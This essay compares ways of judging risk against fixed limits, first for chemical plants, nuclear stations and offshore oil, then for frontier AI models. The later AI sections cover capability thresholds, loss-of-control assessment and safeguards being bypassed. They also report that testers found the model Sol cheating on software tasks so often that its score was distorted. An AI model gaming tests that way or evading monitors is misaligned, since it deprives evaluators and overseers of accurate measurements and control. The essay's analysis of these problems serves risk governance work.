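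Another option is to cap how reliable anyone may claim a system to be. The formula can help set the cap. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that makes the chemical plant's computer fail one time in ten, its overall chance of failing is at least 1 in 10,000 per demand, whatever the designers calculate. With the cap at that level, the plant's assessed risk becomes 1 in 100,000 a year, which exceeds the limit. A more optimistic report on the computer would not lower this figure, but the company could add a simple mechanical shutdown valve that works without the computer. If the valve fails once in 100 demands, independently of the computer, the assessed risk falls to 1 in 10 million a year and the plant meets the limit.

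The regulator also has to cap the reliability claimed for combinations of systems. Otherwise a designer could install two computers, claim a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure for each and multiply them to get 1 in 100 million, ignoring causes that could make both fail together. But a company gets no credit for making a system more reliable than the cap, and caps, like other cautious assumptions, distort comparisons between dangers within the plant.

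### Strength of knowledge

Ord and colleagues include doubt about the analysis in the probability, whereas Aven prefers to report it separately. He describes a risk analyst in the 1970s who estimates that a diver on offshore oil projects has a 1% chance of health problems over the next 30 years. Nothing known at the time strongly suggested a higher figure, but many divers later became seriously ill. Someone given only the 1% figure could not tell how little anyone understood about the effects of diving. In another example, analysts put the chance of a leak on an ageing platform at 10%, assuming that a new maintenance programme will work. A manager who sees only the 10% won't learn that the platform's operations staff doubt that assumption.

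Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, therefore recommends that analysts report a probability together with a rating of the knowledge behind it. They should base the rating on four things:

- how well they can justify their assumptions
- how much reliable and relevant data they have
- how far experts agree
- how well people understand what is going on

In a worked case in *Knowledge in Risk Assessment and Management*, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger assessed the future of their own master's programme. They listed the assumptions behind each probability and rated each assumption by how likely it was to fail, how much that would matter and how much they knew about it. They gave a 25% to 50% chance that the programme would attract fewer good students, and rated their knowledge as medium because the data were only partly relevant and they disagreed about which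 assumptions mattered. They gave at most a 10% chance that the university would reject a proposed new specialism, and rated their knowledge as strong because they knew the people who would decide. When colleagues checked the assessment, it emerged that some staff in the department concerned disliked the proposal, which the researchers had not known when they rated their knowledge as strong.

Aven's slides *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* (2019) apply the idea to food. Food is safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. That leaves open how strong the knowledge has to be. A regulator could make the answer depend on how far the estimate is below the limit:

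| Assessed risk | Strong knowledge | Medium knowledge | Weak knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the limit | Accept | Accept | Do not accept on this evidence |
| Slightly below the limit | Accept | Do not accept on this evidence | Do not accept on this evidence |
| Above the limit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

By this rule, the nuclear station's mean of 8 in 100,000 passes narrowly, so the regulator would accept it only if the supporting knowledge was strong. If the PRA left out earthquakes, the station would not qualify. The chemical plant's estimate is a hundredth of its limit, so the regulator would accept it unless the knowledge was weak. The table's last column is meant to catch estimates that are far below the limit but depend on a poorly supported argument, which the NRC's four regimes could miss. In a checklist for offshore companies, Aven similarly asks whether anyone has made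 a special effort to check the events that analysts dismissed as too improbable to matter.

Researchers disagree about what risk analysis is worth when knowledge is weak. Stirling, as Aven (2010) reports, considers it irrational and unscientific to use risk assessment without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. Aven thinks analysts can always assess a risk, because the purpose is to describe what people know and don't know. In slides for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, Ersdal takes a middle position: people understand the risk well when familiar platforms do familiar work, but for prototypes and unproven methods, analysis can only give insight into the dangers and help compare alternatives. On that view, an engineer could use a PRA to choose between two designs for a prototype, but not to show that either one meets a limit.

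### Should the probability already include it?

Many statisticians would object to rating knowledge separately. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses how uncertain someone is, given everything they know. If an analyst knows little about a shutdown system and therefore thinks it more likely to fail, the probability of failure they assign should already be higher. A regulator who then marks the system down for weak knowledge counts the same doubt twice.

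Aven replies that two equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of knowledge. Suppose one valve has failed 100 times in 10,000 demands, and engineers guess that a new type of valve also has a 1% chance of failing. If each valve fails on its next demand, the estimate for the old one will rise only to 1.01%. The estimate for the new one might rise to about 2%, if the engineers gave their guess as much weight as a record of one failure in 100 demands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between failure rates known from long experience and experts' estimates for a new component, which need much more updating.

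A Bayesian can accept all this. As with the two stations that had the same mean risk, the difference matters if the regulator can wait for more evidence, but it gives no reason to prefer the old valve for a single demand tomorrow.

Aven has a better reply. A full Bayesian analysis would need a distribution covering every parameter and every possible model, which he considers impossible in practice. Analysts instead give a distribution to a few inputs and take the rest for granted. The 10% chance of a leak was conditional on the maintenance programme working, so it did not include the chance that the programme would fail. With a rating of knowledge, analysts can warn the regulator about assumptions like this one.

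This answers the objection as long as the rating covers only doubts that the probability leaves out. When nobody can defensibly estimate the risk if the argument fails, a rating at least avoids inventing a figure. But a rating is a judgement, and a company that wants its plant to pass has an incentive to call its own knowledge strong. The Stavanger researchers learned about the opposition to their proposal only when others checked their work, so a regulator that relies on such ratings should have someone outside the company make them.

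## Objections to fixed limits and the replies

Safety margins, ratings of knowledge and special rules for close results help regulators compare an uncertain estimate with a fixed limit. Some critics think regulators should not make that comparison at all.

### Choosing between options

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the NRC, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people accept options, not risks. A risk always belongs to some activity, which also has costs and benefits. Approving the activity means preferring it to what would happen otherwise, which varies from case to case. The same risk can therefore be worth taking in one case and not in another, so no single number can separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

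On this view, a fixed limit can block a change that would reduce risk, and it can also allow a risk that should be reduced. Suppose an old chemical plant exposes its nearest neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 3 in 10,000, and its owner wants to replace it with one that would lower the risk to 1.2 in 10,000. If the regulator applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 only to new plants, it will refuse the replacement and the neighbours will stay at 3 in 10,000. Another plant has a risk of 8 in 100,000, which a £50,000 valve would reduce to 1 in 100,000. The plant meets the limit without the valve, although hardly anyone would think that saving £50,000 justifies the extra risk.

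An ALARP duty would require the valve. The argument for also keeping an upper limit is that people who compare options usually compare totals, and a good total can hide a high risk to a few people. Suppose a region has to store explosives at one of two equally expensive sites. Ten people live near the first, and each would run a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, so the store would kill one person every 100 years on average. A million people live around the second, and each would run a yearly risk of 2 in 100 million, or one death every 50 years on average.

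Someone who counts only expected deaths will choose the first site. A limit of 1 in 10,000 rules it out, because each of the ten neighbours would run ten times the permitted risk. Protecting them results in one extra death per century among the million. A defender of the limit has to think that protecting the ten justifies this extra death, and can argue that nobody near the second site runs a risk large enough to complain about.

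This does not justify refusing the replacement plant, because the refusal harms the people the limit should protect. The regulator should make an exception, which HSE's framework allows for exceptional reasons. But whether the exception is sound depends on which alternatives were considered. An owner who wants approval at 1.2 in 10,000 has an incentive to compare the new plant with the old one rather than with a safer, more expensive design. Köhler and Høj, in *Introduction to Risk Acceptance Criteria*, favour a relative method, but it requires analysts to identify every relevant action. A fixed limit is useful partly because an applicant cannot change it by leaving out alternatives.

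### Limits and expected utility

Another objection is that limits lead to inconsistent choices. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, someone who prefers X to Y should also prefer a 40% chance of X to a 40% chance of Y, provided that the other 60% brings the same outcome in both cases. *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2008) shows that people who use risk limits may violate this axiom.

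An invented example shows how. An oil company has to choose a platform design before it knows whether a field holds enough oil, which has a 40% chance. The cheap design has a yearly chance of a fatal accident of 2 in 10,000, and the expensive one has a chance of 5 in 100,000. The company always picks the cheapest design that meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If it already knew that the oil was there, it would have to pick the expensive design. Before it knows, there is a 60% chance that it will build no platform and have no accident, so the yearly risk with the cheap design is

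0.4 × 2/10,000 = 8/100,000

This is below the limit, so the company picks the cheap design. Its choice has reversed, although the only difference is a 60% chance of an outcome that is the same for both designs. The inconsistency can also be expensive, because if the company finds oil, it will own a design that breaks the limit.

Abrahamsen and Aven find that limits may also violate the weaker version of the axiom in rank-dependent utility theory. That theory is more permissive than expected utility theory because it lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The strictness of expected utility theory may therefore not fully explain why limits conflict with the axiom.

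A defender can reply that a limit is a constraint or a rule for an institution, and is not meant to express a preference. A shopkeeper can refuse to sell alcohol to anyone under 18 without believing that people become responsible on their 18th birthday. The rule lets thousands of shop assistants make the same decision without judging each customer. Similarly, a regulator uses a risk limit to exclude some options before anyone ranks the rest, and the regulator's staff, companies and courts can all apply the limit. The axioms of decision theory describe how a person should rank options, so breaking them is not obviously a fault in a rule with a different purpose.

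I think this reply works better against the general charge than in the oil field example, where the company's choice is foolish no matter what we call the limit.

 

The regulator can fix that case by requiring analysts to assume that the company builds the platform when they calculate the risk. Anyone who adopts a constraint also has to accept that it will sometimes exclude the option with the best total, as it did with the explosives store.

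### Faults of FN-lines

FN-lines limit how often accidents of each size may happen. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that these limits lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions, and propose minimising the average harm from accidents instead.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the argument with numbers. Let F(N) be the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, and C(N) the highest frequency the line allows. A system's score is

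score = largest value of F(N) / C(N)

A system that scores 1 is just tolerable, and one that scores higher fails. In their example, the line is C(N) = 1/N. A system that has an accident killing 10 people once every 10 years scores exactly 1, and so does a system that has an accident killing 100 people once every 100 years.

Suppose the regulator assesses the two systems together and allows the pair twice the frequency it allows one, or 2/N. Accidents with 10 or more deaths have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year and the line allows 0.2, so the score is 0.55. At 100 deaths the ratio is 0.5. The pair therefore appears to be well within the limit, although two systems that are just tolerable should make a pair that is just tolerable.

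The same arithmetic can make two systems that fail separately pass together. If both accidents happened 50% more often, each system would score 1.5 and fail, but the pair would score 0.825 and pass. An operator could get two intolerable systems approved by submitting them as one. A limit on expected deaths avoids this problem because expected deaths add. Each original system kills one person a year on average and the pair kills two, so a limit of one death a year per system gives the same result whether the systems are judged separately or together.

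The fault arises because the score depends only on the point where a system comes closest to the line. Høj, in *F-N Criterion lines*, compares two systems that just meet a line of 0.01/N. The first has a single size of accident and causes 0.01 deaths a year on average. The second touches the line at every number of deaths. Its average is the sum of F(N) over all N, so if its largest accident kills 1,000 people, the result is

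0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075

The line treats the two systems as equally acceptable, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people.

Høj also criticises steep lines. For a system with one size of accident, a slope of −2 amounts to giving an accident with N deaths N² times the weight of a single death. If one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as 7 trillion, of which the deaths account for only 7 billion. With a slope of −3, the loss would be 7,000 trillion francs, more than 70 times the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents instead of representing them by a slope.

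The reply that a limit is a constraint is a weak defence of FN-lines. A limit on individual risk protects a particular neighbour, who has grounds for complaint if the regulator ignores it, whereas an FN-line protects nobody in particular and is meant to control total harm, which it measures badly. A regulator especially worried about disasters could give large accidents a modest extra weight and add up the weighted harm. That would avoid the inconsistency, though the regulator would have to defend the weight.

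### Meeting the limit or reducing the risk

Limits may also change how companies behave. A company that has met a limit has less reason to spend money on reducing risk further. Its analysts then work to show that it has met the limit, and the company treats the highest risk the regulator would tolerate as its goal.

Much of this debate concerns Norwegian offshore oil, where operators have to set their own limits. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria in the offshore oil and gas industry*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) reported a common belief that a risk analysis was meaningless without a limit. They proposed a system with no predefined limits, in which companies would look for cost-effective improvements.

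The regulator later commissioned a review, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020). According to the review, companies use risk analyses largely for "trivial" verification of limits they are already known to meet, rather than to understand their systems or compare alternatives. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regulator had said the same in its brief for the project and Aven had already argued against limits.

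The review's argument about uncertainty is more original. Where engineers know the technology well, Abrahamsen and colleagues think specific requirements for equipment, with a qualitative check for surprises, can replace a numerical limit. Where the technology is new, they think a calculated risk leaves out too much for a comparison with a limit to help. Numerical limits are therefore usable mainly where equipment requirements could replace them. As one alternative, the review suggests that companies argue their risk is no higher than the industry's present level, considering knowledge and robustness as well as probability. But the industry's present level is still a limit, and an outsider would find it harder to check than a numerical one.

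Vinnem (2021) reports in *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* that nearly all the operators use the same average limit, 10 deaths per 100 million hours that people spend on a platform, on or off shift. Someone who spends a third of the year offshore would run a yearly risk of death of about 3 in 10,000 at that limit. The companies had kept the limit unchanged for more than 20 years, while the actual risk fell by a factor of almost ten. Vinnem puts the risk on production platforms, including the risk from rare major accidents, at slightly over 1 death per 100 million hours.

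People spent about 55.5 million hours on these platforms in 2020, so a risk equal to the limit would have meant five or six deaths that year. (Vinnem puts the figure at one death every two years, which would match a limit ten times lower.) The platforms had only two fatal accidents between 2001 and 2020. A limit so far above the actual risk has almost no influence on an ordinary platform. Vinnem assumes that companies keep it high to leave themselves free to try unconventional designs.

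These figures show that the limit did not drive improvement in those years, but they do not show that it held improvement back, since the risk fell while the limit was in force. Forty years after limits were introduced on the Norwegian shelf, Haugen (2021) asked in *Refleksjoner fra en praktiker i akademia* whether they had made the shelf safer. He concluded that scientific methods could not answer this, because too many other things had improved at the same time.

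Vinnem helped write the 2005 proposal, but by 2021 he advised against abolishing limits. He said the earlier idea suited an industry of a few large operators who were willing to pay for extra safety. Many smaller companies had since arrived, and the fall in oil prices after 2014 had made everyone focus on costs. Norwegian companies already had a duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but he thought it had never had much effect on their work. Some used cost-benefit analysis to justify not adopting a safety measure that was already accepted practice, which he calls "negative ALARP". He expected this to become more common if limits were abolished.

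Vinnem was also worried about platforms that have no permanent crew and few safety systems. If workers on such a platform face a risk of 50 deaths per 100 million hours, and the company staffs it for 10% of the year, the average over the whole year is 5, half the usual limit. But a maintenance crew that travels from one such platform to the next would face a risk of 50 whenever it was at work. He argues that workers should have the same protection however short their visit. A company with only an ALARP duty could argue that full protection costs too much for so few hours, and the crew could not appeal to a fixed limit.

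Vinnem's first choice was for operators to justify their limits in each field's development plan, so that the regulator could reject the plan if a limit was too high. His second was for the regulator to keep the rules and press companies to revise their limits. Britain relies more on ALARP, apparently with some success. But he notes that British courts give the ALARP duty more force, that companies have to document the measures they reject, and that an upper limit still applies.

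Vinnem's company wrote this report on its own initiative, according to Havtil, as the Norwegian regulator is now called. A follow-up, summarised in Havtil's *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria*, tested four approaches on four practical cases. The approaches ranged from abolishing the required limits to strengthening them, and the follow-up found advantages and disadvantages in all of them. The requirement is still in place. Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk* gives 1 January 2018 as the date of its last change, and Havtil's 2026 guidance still covers it. Draft rules for seabed mining from Havtil (2025) also refer to acceptance criteria.

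### Four methods applied to one plant

Suppose 20 people live beside a chemical plant that will run for another 25 years, and each has an assessed yearly risk of death of 4 in 10,000. A shutdown valve would cost £1 million and halve the risk to 2 in 10,000. Adding a blast wall for another £7 million would reduce it to 5 in 100,000. The valve would prevent 0.1 deaths on average, at £10 million per death prevented. The wall would prevent a further 0.075, at about £93 million per death.

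Cost-benefit analysis requires the owner to pay up to £2 million to prevent a death. ALARP requires up to ten times as much, because the owner can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate. A limit plus ALARP also requires the neighbours' risk to be below 1 in 10,000. The table shows what each method requires if the assessed risk is right, and what it would require if analysts discovered that all their estimates were wrong by a factor of ten.

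| Method | Assessed risk is right | True risk is ten times higher | True risk is ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Nothing | Valve | Nothing |
| ALARP alone | Valve | Valve and wall | Nothing |
| Comparison of options | Valve and wall safest, then valve alone | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Limit plus ALARP | Valve and wall | Closure | Nothing |

Without a fixed limit, the decision still depends on an uncertain risk estimate, which is used to weigh a measure's benefit against its cost. The results of cost-benefit analysis and ALARP also change when the estimated risk changes by a factor of ten, because the estimated number of deaths a measure prevents changes by the same factor. People would then disagree about whether £2 million is the right value for preventing a death, or about what "grossly disproportionate" means, instead of whether 1 in 10,000 is the right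 limit.

Cost-benefit analysis does make mistakes in close cases less serious. If preventing a death is valued at £2 million, a £1 million measure that would prevent 0.49 deaths is worth £980,000, and an owner who buys it by mistake loses only £20,000. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, a plant worth hundreds of millions of pounds might have to close because its risk was estimated at 1.05 in 10,000 instead of 0.95.

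Any spending rule used alone, including cost-benefit analysis and ALARP, can leave a few people at high risk. If only two people lived beside the plant, the valve would cost £100 million per death prevented, and ALARP would no longer require it. Köhler and Høj, who prefer relative comparisons, accept that absolute limits become relevant when the only available safety measures are very inefficient.

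Comparing options is the only one of the four methods that removes some of the uncertainty. Vinnem notes that doubts affecting every option equally do not change the difference between them. This is true of the ranking, but the number of deaths prevented still depends on those doubts. The method also works only for errors that the options share. Suppose two designs have median risks of 2 and 3 in 100,000, each with an error factor of 10. The first design is certainly safer if both estimates are wrong by the same factor, but there is only about a 58% chance that it is safer if the errors are independent. A ranking also does not show whether even the safest option is safe enough.

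No method allows for accidents that analysts have left out. If they forgot that a lorry could hit the tank, all four methods undervalue the wall that would stop the lorry. Requirements for specific equipment, like the Norwegian rule on fireproof panels, can help. Norway also requires free-fall lifeboats on offshore installations, whatever a company's risk analysis shows.

A limit plus ALARP protects the neighbours best, but in this case it is also the most sensitive to errors in the risk estimate, which could change the required action from nothing to closing the plant. The regulator could limit the consequences of a mistake by acting in stages. It could require the valve at once, which would waste £1 million if the true risk was ten times lower, and have the risk studied further before making the owner choose between a £7 million wall and closing the plant.

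## Limits on the risk from frontier AI models

The owner of a chemical plant can look up how often valves stick and tanks leak. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, have no such records for the harms that worry people most, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon or people losing control of the model. They still have to decide whether to release each model, and most base that decision on what the model can do rather than on how likely it is to cause harm.

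Frontier AI developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safety measures. A developer might require stronger safeguards for any model that could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. A risk limit would instead cap the chance that someone uses the model to kill, say, 1,000 people within a year. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the agreed wording let them use either capability thresholds or risk limits.

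### Why developers test abilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, so analysts depend on risk models and expert opinion, and they don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them and which targets are vulnerable.

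A model's abilities are easier to measure than its risk, because a developer can give the model a set of tasks and count how many it completes. But two equally able models can pose very different risks. If one is offered to the public and the other only to 50 vetted laboratories, a terrorist is far more likely to get hold of the first. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared.

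Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that was. They think this can make thresholds too strict, since a dangerous ability does little damage if people who want to cause harm cannot use it. Ignoring likelihood could also make a threshold too lenient if there are more attackers than the developer expects.

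Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still relied mainly on capability thresholds in April 2026. They object that a developer can hardly justify a particular safeguard, or judge how strong it should be, unless someone has linked the threshold to a specific kind of accident or attack. Thresholds also suit some harms badly. A model that discriminates against job applicants violates their rights even if it scores poorly on capability tests.

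European law uses an even cruder measure to decide which models need close attention. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that every frontier model exceeded in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Koessler and colleagues consider the amount of computation a useful first filter because developers know it early, but they think it predicts risk too poorly to determine whether a model is acceptable.

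### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose using both risk limits and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk limit. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests each new AI model against it.

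Suppose the limit lets an AI model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. If analysts think that five groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 2 in 100,000. The developer sets the capability threshold at the level of ability that would cause that increase. If an intelligence agency knows of 50 such groups, the permitted increase falls to 2 in a million, and the threshold has to be lower.

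The threshold is therefore no more certain than the risk estimate behind it. The developer still benefits because analysts make the difficult estimate in advance, when nobody has a finished model to defend and outside experts have time to criticise the estimate. Using the same risk limit for different threats can also reveal inconsistencies. A developer who chooses thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons separately may accept a hundred times as much risk from one as from the other without noticing.

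For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests. It might also keep a capability threshold that looks too lenient given the risk estimate, because the capability brings large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable.

This flexibility is reasonable when an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but for years to come developers could avoid acting on the limit by calling the estimate unreliable. Koessler and colleagues mention a stricter version, in which the regulator could veto the release. Someone who does not profit from the model would then decide whether to discount a high estimate.

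Whoever sets a limit also has to specify which harms count and over what period. A 12-month period would fit a company's planning year but exclude harm from a weapon that takes three years to build. Critics object that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its developers to be responsible for all of them. Koessler and colleagues reply that a limit can cover some effects, such as attacks that use the model directly, and leave out others, such as job losses caused by it. They think limits are easiest to defend for single events that cause large-scale harm, with no other company involved between the developer and the harm.

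### Risk models since 2024

Researchers have since begun to build the risk models this proposal needs, and Ziosi and colleagues describe several from 2025. Rodriguez and others looked for the steps that cost attackers the most and estimated how much cheaper AI makes them. Murray and others divided representative attacks into steps, estimated how each would go without AI, and used AI models' test scores to judge how much AI changes each one. They then combined the steps into an overall estimate, and researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

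In one simple example, criminals use AI to collect the email addresses of small companies, write convincing messages and produce software that locks the victims' files until they pay. AI might let the criminals attack more companies and succeed more often, so the estimate has to include both the number of attacks and their success rate.

Estimating the probability of an attack step by step makes the assumptions visible, but errors in the estimates multiply, as they do in a plant's PRA. If five experts each estimate the probability of one step, and a shared bias makes every estimate a third of the true value, the product is 1/243 of the true value.

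Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different expert estimate each step, because a company has an incentive to produce low estimates. For a biological attack, one expert might assess how much AI helps someone to think of a plan, another might assess how much it helps them to acquire the material, and others might assess the later steps, up to the material's release. An expert who sees only one step can't easily adjust their estimate to bring the total below the limit. However, separating the steps doesn't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

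There is even less evidence for estimating the risk of loss of control, because it has no historical record. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposes using evidence from inside the developer's company. Assessors would examine incidents involving the developer's AI agents and ask whether training may have hidden signs of worse behaviour. They would also judge whether the agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research. The answers would not produce a probability, but they would cover behaviour and safeguards that a test of ability leaves out.

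### The European margin requirement

The European Union's guidance for developers includes a safety margin. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to define "systemic risk tiers" for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Developers must define the tiers by what models can do, though they may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The Code is voluntary and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

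Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may use words such as "unlikely" and "high". They must then explain how their tiers keep the risk acceptable. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues proposed, except that "acceptable" has no numerical definition.

When developers compare a model with their tiers, they have to include a margin for three uncertainties. The source of the risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be weak, perhaps because testers did not elicit the model's full capabilities. Safeguards may also fail, because people bypass them or switch them off, or because something subverts them.

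Suppose a developer's threshold is a score of 60% on a test of planning laboratory work. The developer expects better software tools to add 10 points after release, and thinks more skilled testers might have scored 5 points higher. Its acceptance limit should then be 45%. It should make a separate allowance for safeguards that fail. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 90% once attackers have practised, ten times as many dangerous requests get through. A developer that publishes a model's parameters needs an especially wide margin, because it cannot take back the copies if the model turns out to be more capable than it thought.

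In its text, the European Commission tells developers to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, which is a sound basis for choosing the size of a margin. If a developer's earlier models scored 10 points higher a year after release than in its own tests, 10 points is a reasonable starting margin for the next model. NASA based its allowance for unknown risks on the same kind of comparison.

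But the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin and sets no minimum, so a developer could claim that one point was enough. The main check is that the developer has to describe the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office before release, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess it again.

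Ziosi and colleagues report that developers "often fail" to include the safety margins that such documents require. They do not count the failures or name the developers, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Some developers may have allowed for error by setting a low threshold instead of stating a separate margin. That could protect the public equally well, but outsiders could not check the allowance, and a later team might raise the threshold without realising why it was low.

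### Decisions without a clear finding

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold for stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These protections were for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required them if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to leave the protections out, and "sufficiently far below" served as an unquantified safety margin.

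Anthropic decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold. When Claude Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic still had not determined whether the model needed the protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It did conclude that the model did not need ASL-4 protections.

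The protections included programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of dangerous information, rewards for people who found ways around those programs, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of a file as large as the model. Anthropic expected people to find new ways past the blocks, and planned to keep improving the blocks and testing the model. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

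The decision was easier than refusing permission for a power station because Anthropic would release the model either way. If the protections were unnecessary, they would use some extra computing and the programs would block some harmless requests by mistake. Under the rule for weighing the harm from each error, a developer who thinks that wrongly omitting protections is 99 times as bad as wrongly adding them should add them once the chance that they are needed exceeds 1%. It can reach that conclusion while knowing very little about the model.

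Preparation also mattered, because if the protections had not been ready, the cautious choice would have meant delaying the release, a much greater sacrifice for a company. The case therefore shows that a developer can act on a doubtful result when caution requires fairly little sacrifice, but it gives little indication of what the same company would do if caution meant giving up a product. A cautious classification also does not show that the protections were strong enough.

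OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said it was "treating" all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, wording that also avoids a firm finding. It had fitted safeguards to match, and stated that none of the models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

A developer can treat a model as High without proving that it is, and a rating that is too high leads to unnecessary safeguards. The statement about self-improvement needs stronger evidence, because if it is wrong, the models lack safeguards they should have. The ratings are also too coarse to show how far a model is from the boundary. Sol and Luna have the same cybersecurity rating, although one is the flagship and the other is the cheapest of the three.

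### One model, three measurements

Sol also shows how much a test result can depend on scoring. Before Sol's release, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on a set of software tasks. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same setup.

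A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours. It completes three honestly, passes four by cheating, and fails the other three. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 50 hours. If they count cheating as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 50 hours. If they discard the four tasks, the model has completed three out of six, and its horizon is exactly 50 hours.

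R&D World reports the three results METR obtained for Sol. The table compares them with a hypothetical capability threshold of 50 hours and an acceptance limit of 10 hours for a developer who wants a fivefold margin.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | Threshold of 50 hours | Acceptance limit of 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | Below | Above |
| Discarded | 71 hours | Above | Above |
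| As success | Over 270 hours | Above | Above |

Without a margin, the choice of scoring rule decides whether Sol crosses the threshold. Even the middle figure is inconclusive, because its confidence interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. With the 10-hour acceptance limit, all three results and every value in that interval lead to the same decision. But a developer would have to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who knew them could pick a factor of four and let the model pass if judged by the lowest figure.

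METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. The highest is far outside the range that its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts removed some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The lowest would make Sol about as capable as the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable than Claude Mythos.

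METR normally counts cheating as failure. Having a fixed rule prevents testers from choosing whichever score suits them, and this one makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do without cheating. But it is lenient for a safety threshold, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly. Counting every cheat as a success would be too strict, since the model may have cheated because it could not do the task.

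None of these numbers is an estimate of risk. A time horizon doesn't specify a harmful event, its severity or its likelihood, so a 50-hour threshold would need a risk model to justify it. The horizon also omits the model's tendency to cheat, which the test revealed. A model that often breaks the rules to get a good score may be harder to control than an equally able one that follows them, yet METR's standard rule lowers its score for cheating, which makes it look safer against a capability threshold.

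### Added risk and the choice of baseline

Terrorism and computer crime existed before frontier AI, so many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. The argument is that a decision about a model should depend on what the decision changes. If everyone can already get the same help from a textbook or an older model, withholding the new one does not protect anyone. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer this approach where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

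The result depends on the baseline, and developers use different ones. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large total increase. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 without frontier AI, and each new model is allowed to add up to 1 in 10,000 to the existing chance. Ten models could each stay within that limit and together double the original chance. American nuclear regulators guard against this by asking how much risk a plant's earlier changes have added, but no AI developer controls all the earlier models.

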